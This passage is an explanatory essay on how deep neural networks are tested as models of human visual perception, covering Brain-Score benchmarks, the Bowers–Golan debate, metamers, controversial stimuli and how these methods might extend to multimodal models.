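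The full reply, printed with the article by Bowers and colleagues, gives an early result for one of the cited studies, which had concluded that deep networks fail to capture how people perceive the overall configuration of a shape. After the Brain-Score team turned that study into a benchmark, some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data. Some of the other alleged failures had not really been tested. Two cited studies had tested networks without collecting comparable data from people, and three more had measured things such as reaction times, which most networks don't yet predict in any standard way.

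A benchmark can hide what an experiment found by averaging over its conditions. Bowers and colleagues point out that Brain-Score included a study comparing photographs with line drawings, but averaged the results over all conditions. Suppose one network predicts 80% of people's answers to photographs and 40% of their answers to drawings, while another predicts 60% of both. Both average 60%, although only the first does worse on drawings than on photographs. To detect this difference, benchmarks would need to score the effect of each change to the images separately.

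In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) concede that networks should explain many psychological findings that they currently don't. But they argue that no list of failures can refute neural networks in general, because a large enough network can imitate practically any process. Each trained network is a separate hypothesis, and researchers can use its failures to decide what to change. For example, the discovery that networks rely on texture led to training methods that make them rely more on shape.

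This defence is right, but it also limits what a success can show. If networks can imitate almost anything, finding one that matches people is unsurprising and does little to support networks as a theory of the brain. The interesting claims concern a particular design, training method or set of images.

Golan and colleagues also reject the choice between photographs and controlled experiments. They count metamers, adversarial images and controversial stimuli among the severe tests that are possible because networks take images as input. They have a good case by Mayo's standard, because a search for a network's worst mistakes is much more likely to expose a false model than another thousand photographs are. It can also find mistakes that no psychologist would have thought to look for.

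Metamers usually don't test a specific hypothesis. If people see only static in a metamer, the network has discarded something they need, but the static doesn't show whether it was the outline, the arrangement of the parts or something we have no name for. The image of a cat in elephant skin tests a single cue, so its result is easier to interpret. The two approaches work well together when researchers also change one thing in the network. For example, comparing AlexNet's metamers with and without the correction for aliasing linked some of the unrecognisable images to that flaw.

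It is hard to tell how much the field has changed since 2023. In the more recent comment on Error Statistics, Bowers welcomes a Brain-Score competition that asked researchers to devise tests that make models fail, but says journals and conferences still prefer studies that find similarities. Bowers's group has built a collection of controlled tests called MindSet: Vision, which Bowers says was rejected three times in total by two leading machine-learning conferences. A few rejections, reported by one of the researchers whose work was rejected, are weak evidence of a general bias. If there is such a bias, the published literature will make similarities between people and networks look more common than they are.

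### From classifiers to models that use language

Nearly all of these tests use networks that sort images into fixed categories or learn features for doing so. Many current AI models are multimodal: they take a picture and a question and reply in words. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described so far synthesised images from a multimodal model and asked people to judge them, so their results can't be assumed to apply to such models.

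Part of the logic carries over to models that answer questions about images. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model works on those numbers along with the question. If two images produce the same numbers, the language model can't distinguish them, whatever the question. Metamers made at the encoder's output would therefore show which differences between images no prompt could recover.

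Multimodal models have to read signs, count objects and describe colours as well as name things, so their encoders may need to keep much more of the picture than a classifier does. People might recognise these models' metamers easily just because so much of the picture is kept, as they would with a program that simply copies its input. With controversial images, a multimodal model's answer can change with the wording of the question. The model can also reply that a picture shows only noise, an option that most classifiers lack. The model's maker may not reveal its internal responses or even its probabilities, which would rule out some methods of synthesis and slow down others.

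Networks that learn from pictures and text together have produced some encouraging results. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, makes mistakes more like people's than earlier networks did, although a substantial gap remained. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators relied on shape much as people do, handled unusual images almost as well as people, and made similar errors. But neither result comes from images synthesised to expose the weaknesses of the network being tested. Robust classifiers had also looked much more human until Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which the classifiers disagreed.
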